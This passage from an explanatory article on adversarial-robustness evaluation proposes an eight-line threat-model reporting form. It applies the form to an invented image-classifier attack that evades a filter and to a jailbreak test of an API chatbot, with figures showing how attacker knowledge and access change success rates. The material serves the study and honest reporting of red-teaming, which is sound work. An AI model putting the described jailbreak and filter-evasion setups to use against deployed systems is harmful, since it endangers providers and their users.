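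Later papers extend the objection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to software that looks for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't see the software's gradients and aren't meant to be able to query it, so the paper considers simple changes made without feedback the more practical threat. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on real cloud services do worse than research papers suggest. Common mistakes in testing partly explain why those papers claimed success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries.

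An attacker without gradients may be able to run a cruder version of a gradient-based search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses the gradient-based search GCG, but assumes that a real attacker would try random changes and keep the best. That is plausible, but random search probably takes more trials, so the white-box success rate shows what is possible rather than what an outsider could achieve in a realistic number of trials.

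Whether the objection holds also depends on the system. Anyone can read the source code of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, or download a language model with public weights, so white-box access is realistic for attackers on these systems.

The two sides disagree less than the title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, but argue that a company with a limited budget should first deal with attacks that are likely and damaging. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also accepts that the right test depends on its purpose, and contrasts a spam filter whose attackers can't reach the model with a self-driving car whose designers want to know the worst case. A white-box test is the better way to find out whether a defence works at all. To estimate how often attackers will get past a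 private system, the tester has to give the attacker realistic access and account for the resources an attack takes.

### A reporting form

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Goals and capabilities each cover several things that can change a result, so a practical form needs more lines:

1. Goal: what the attacker wants, and whether any wrong output will do.
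2. Success test: the rule or judge that decides whether an output counts.
3. Permitted changes: the admissible set.
4. Inputs covered: which images or requests, and who chose them.
5. Knowledge: what the attacker knows about each component, including the defence.
6. Access: what the attacker can send, observe and change.
7. Query and sampling budget: how many attempts the attacker gets, and how the results combine.
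8. Model version and settings: enough detail for someone else to test the same system.

The changes a threat model permits also determine what counts as breaking a defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a defence claimed to withstand changes of up to 1.5 in straight-line distance. An attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.1 may reveal a useful weakness, but it doesn't disprove the claim, because many small pixel changes can add up to a straight-line distance above 1.5.

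The budget is easy to underreport. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out that papers present new gradient attacks as better than old ones after allowing the old and new attacks different numbers of calls to the model. Comparing attacks by number of steps isn't always fair either, because a step of one attack can take much longer than a step of another. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend comparing transfer attacks by running time. For jailbreaks with adjustable settings, Maple and colleagues ask researchers to list every version they tried and give the success rate of each. They think this adds little work, since anyone who reports the best version must already have run the others.

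Query counts also leave out human work. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 competition in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded on every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team had two people and made its last submission on day 42, though this overstates its effort because it had deliberately waited to see how others did. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12. The team with the most queries had automated them and probably spent little time on the attack, so the ranking by queries was a poor guide to human effort.

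Nguyen and colleagues give a good example of the last line. For two of their models, they state the temperature (0.8), the number of most probable tokens to sample from (40), the share of total probability those tokens must cover (0.9), the repetition penalty (1.1), the maximum context length (2,048 tokens) and the random seed (0).

The table fills in the form for two invented tests. In the image test, the classifier has a filter that rejects suspicious images. The limit of 8/255 is the one for CIFAR-10 that Fenaux and colleagues took from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. The chatbot test is based on *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), in which the attacker sends one prompt, sees one response and knows nothing about the weights, system prompt or hidden settings. That benchmark excludes attacks that adapt over several turns. The chatbot test is looser because the attacker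 may try out wordings first.

| Line | Image classifier | Chatbot reached through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | Usable help with a stated harmful request |
| Success test | The filter accepts the altered image, and the label differs from the original's correct label | A named judge model, following published instructions, scores the answer above 0.5; two people check 200 of its verdicts |
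| Permitted changes | Up to 8/255 per pixel value | Any user message of up to 2,000 tokens |
| Inputs covered | 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, drawn at random from those that the system accepts and labels correctly | 200 requests, fixed before the test, each also sent in plain form |
| Knowledge | Architecture, weights, training data and the filter's design and weights | Public documentation only; no knowledge of the weights, system prompt or filters |
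| Access | Can compute gradients through the classifier and the filter; can't change either | Can send messages and read the text of replies; can't see probabilities, set the temperature, write the system prompt or fine-tune |
| Query and sampling budget | Five searches of 100 gradient steps per image; a success in any search counts | 20 trial messages per request, then one answer to the final wording in a new conversation; only that answer counts |
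| Model version and settings | Published weight files; image size and preparation stated; no randomness | Dated model name and test dates; provider's default temperature; answers of up to 1,000 tokens; provider's filters on |

The plain requests should get as many answers as the final wordings, in this case one each. The image test should also include a check that doubling the number of steps wouldn't produce many more successes. Otherwise, a low success rate may only mean the search stopped too early.

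### The effect of one missing line

Suppose the attacker in the image test doesn't know about the filter. The search fools the classifier on 900 of the 1,000 images, but the filter rejects 800 of those, so the success rate is 10%. A second attacker knows about the filter and searches for images that get past both the classifier and the filter. This is harder than fooling the classifier alone, but it works on 700 images, so the success rate is 70%. The two tests differ only in the knowledge line. If a report leaves that line out, a reader who sees "10% at 8/255" may think the system is safe against an attacker who has studied it.

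Suppose the attack on the chatbot succeeds on 60 of the 200 requests, or 30%, and the report omits the access line. The table shows how the meaning of that figure depends on what the attacker could do.

| The attacker could | What the 30% would mean |
|---|---|
| Only send user messages | An ordinary user with the same skill and budget could expect similar results |
| Also write the system prompt | The result applies to developers who build on the model, but users of a finished application may not be able to repeat it |
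| Also set the temperature | Some of the successes may come from the setting, and the provider could prevent those by fixing the temperature |
| Also fine-tune the model beforehand | The weakness may be in the fine-tuning service, and the wording of the requests may have made no difference |

In the fine-tuning case, the plain requests help separate the two explanations. If they also succeed about 30% of the time on the fine-tuned model, the special wording added little. If they succeed only 2% of the time, most of the effect comes from the wording, although it may work only on a model that someone has already fine-tuned.
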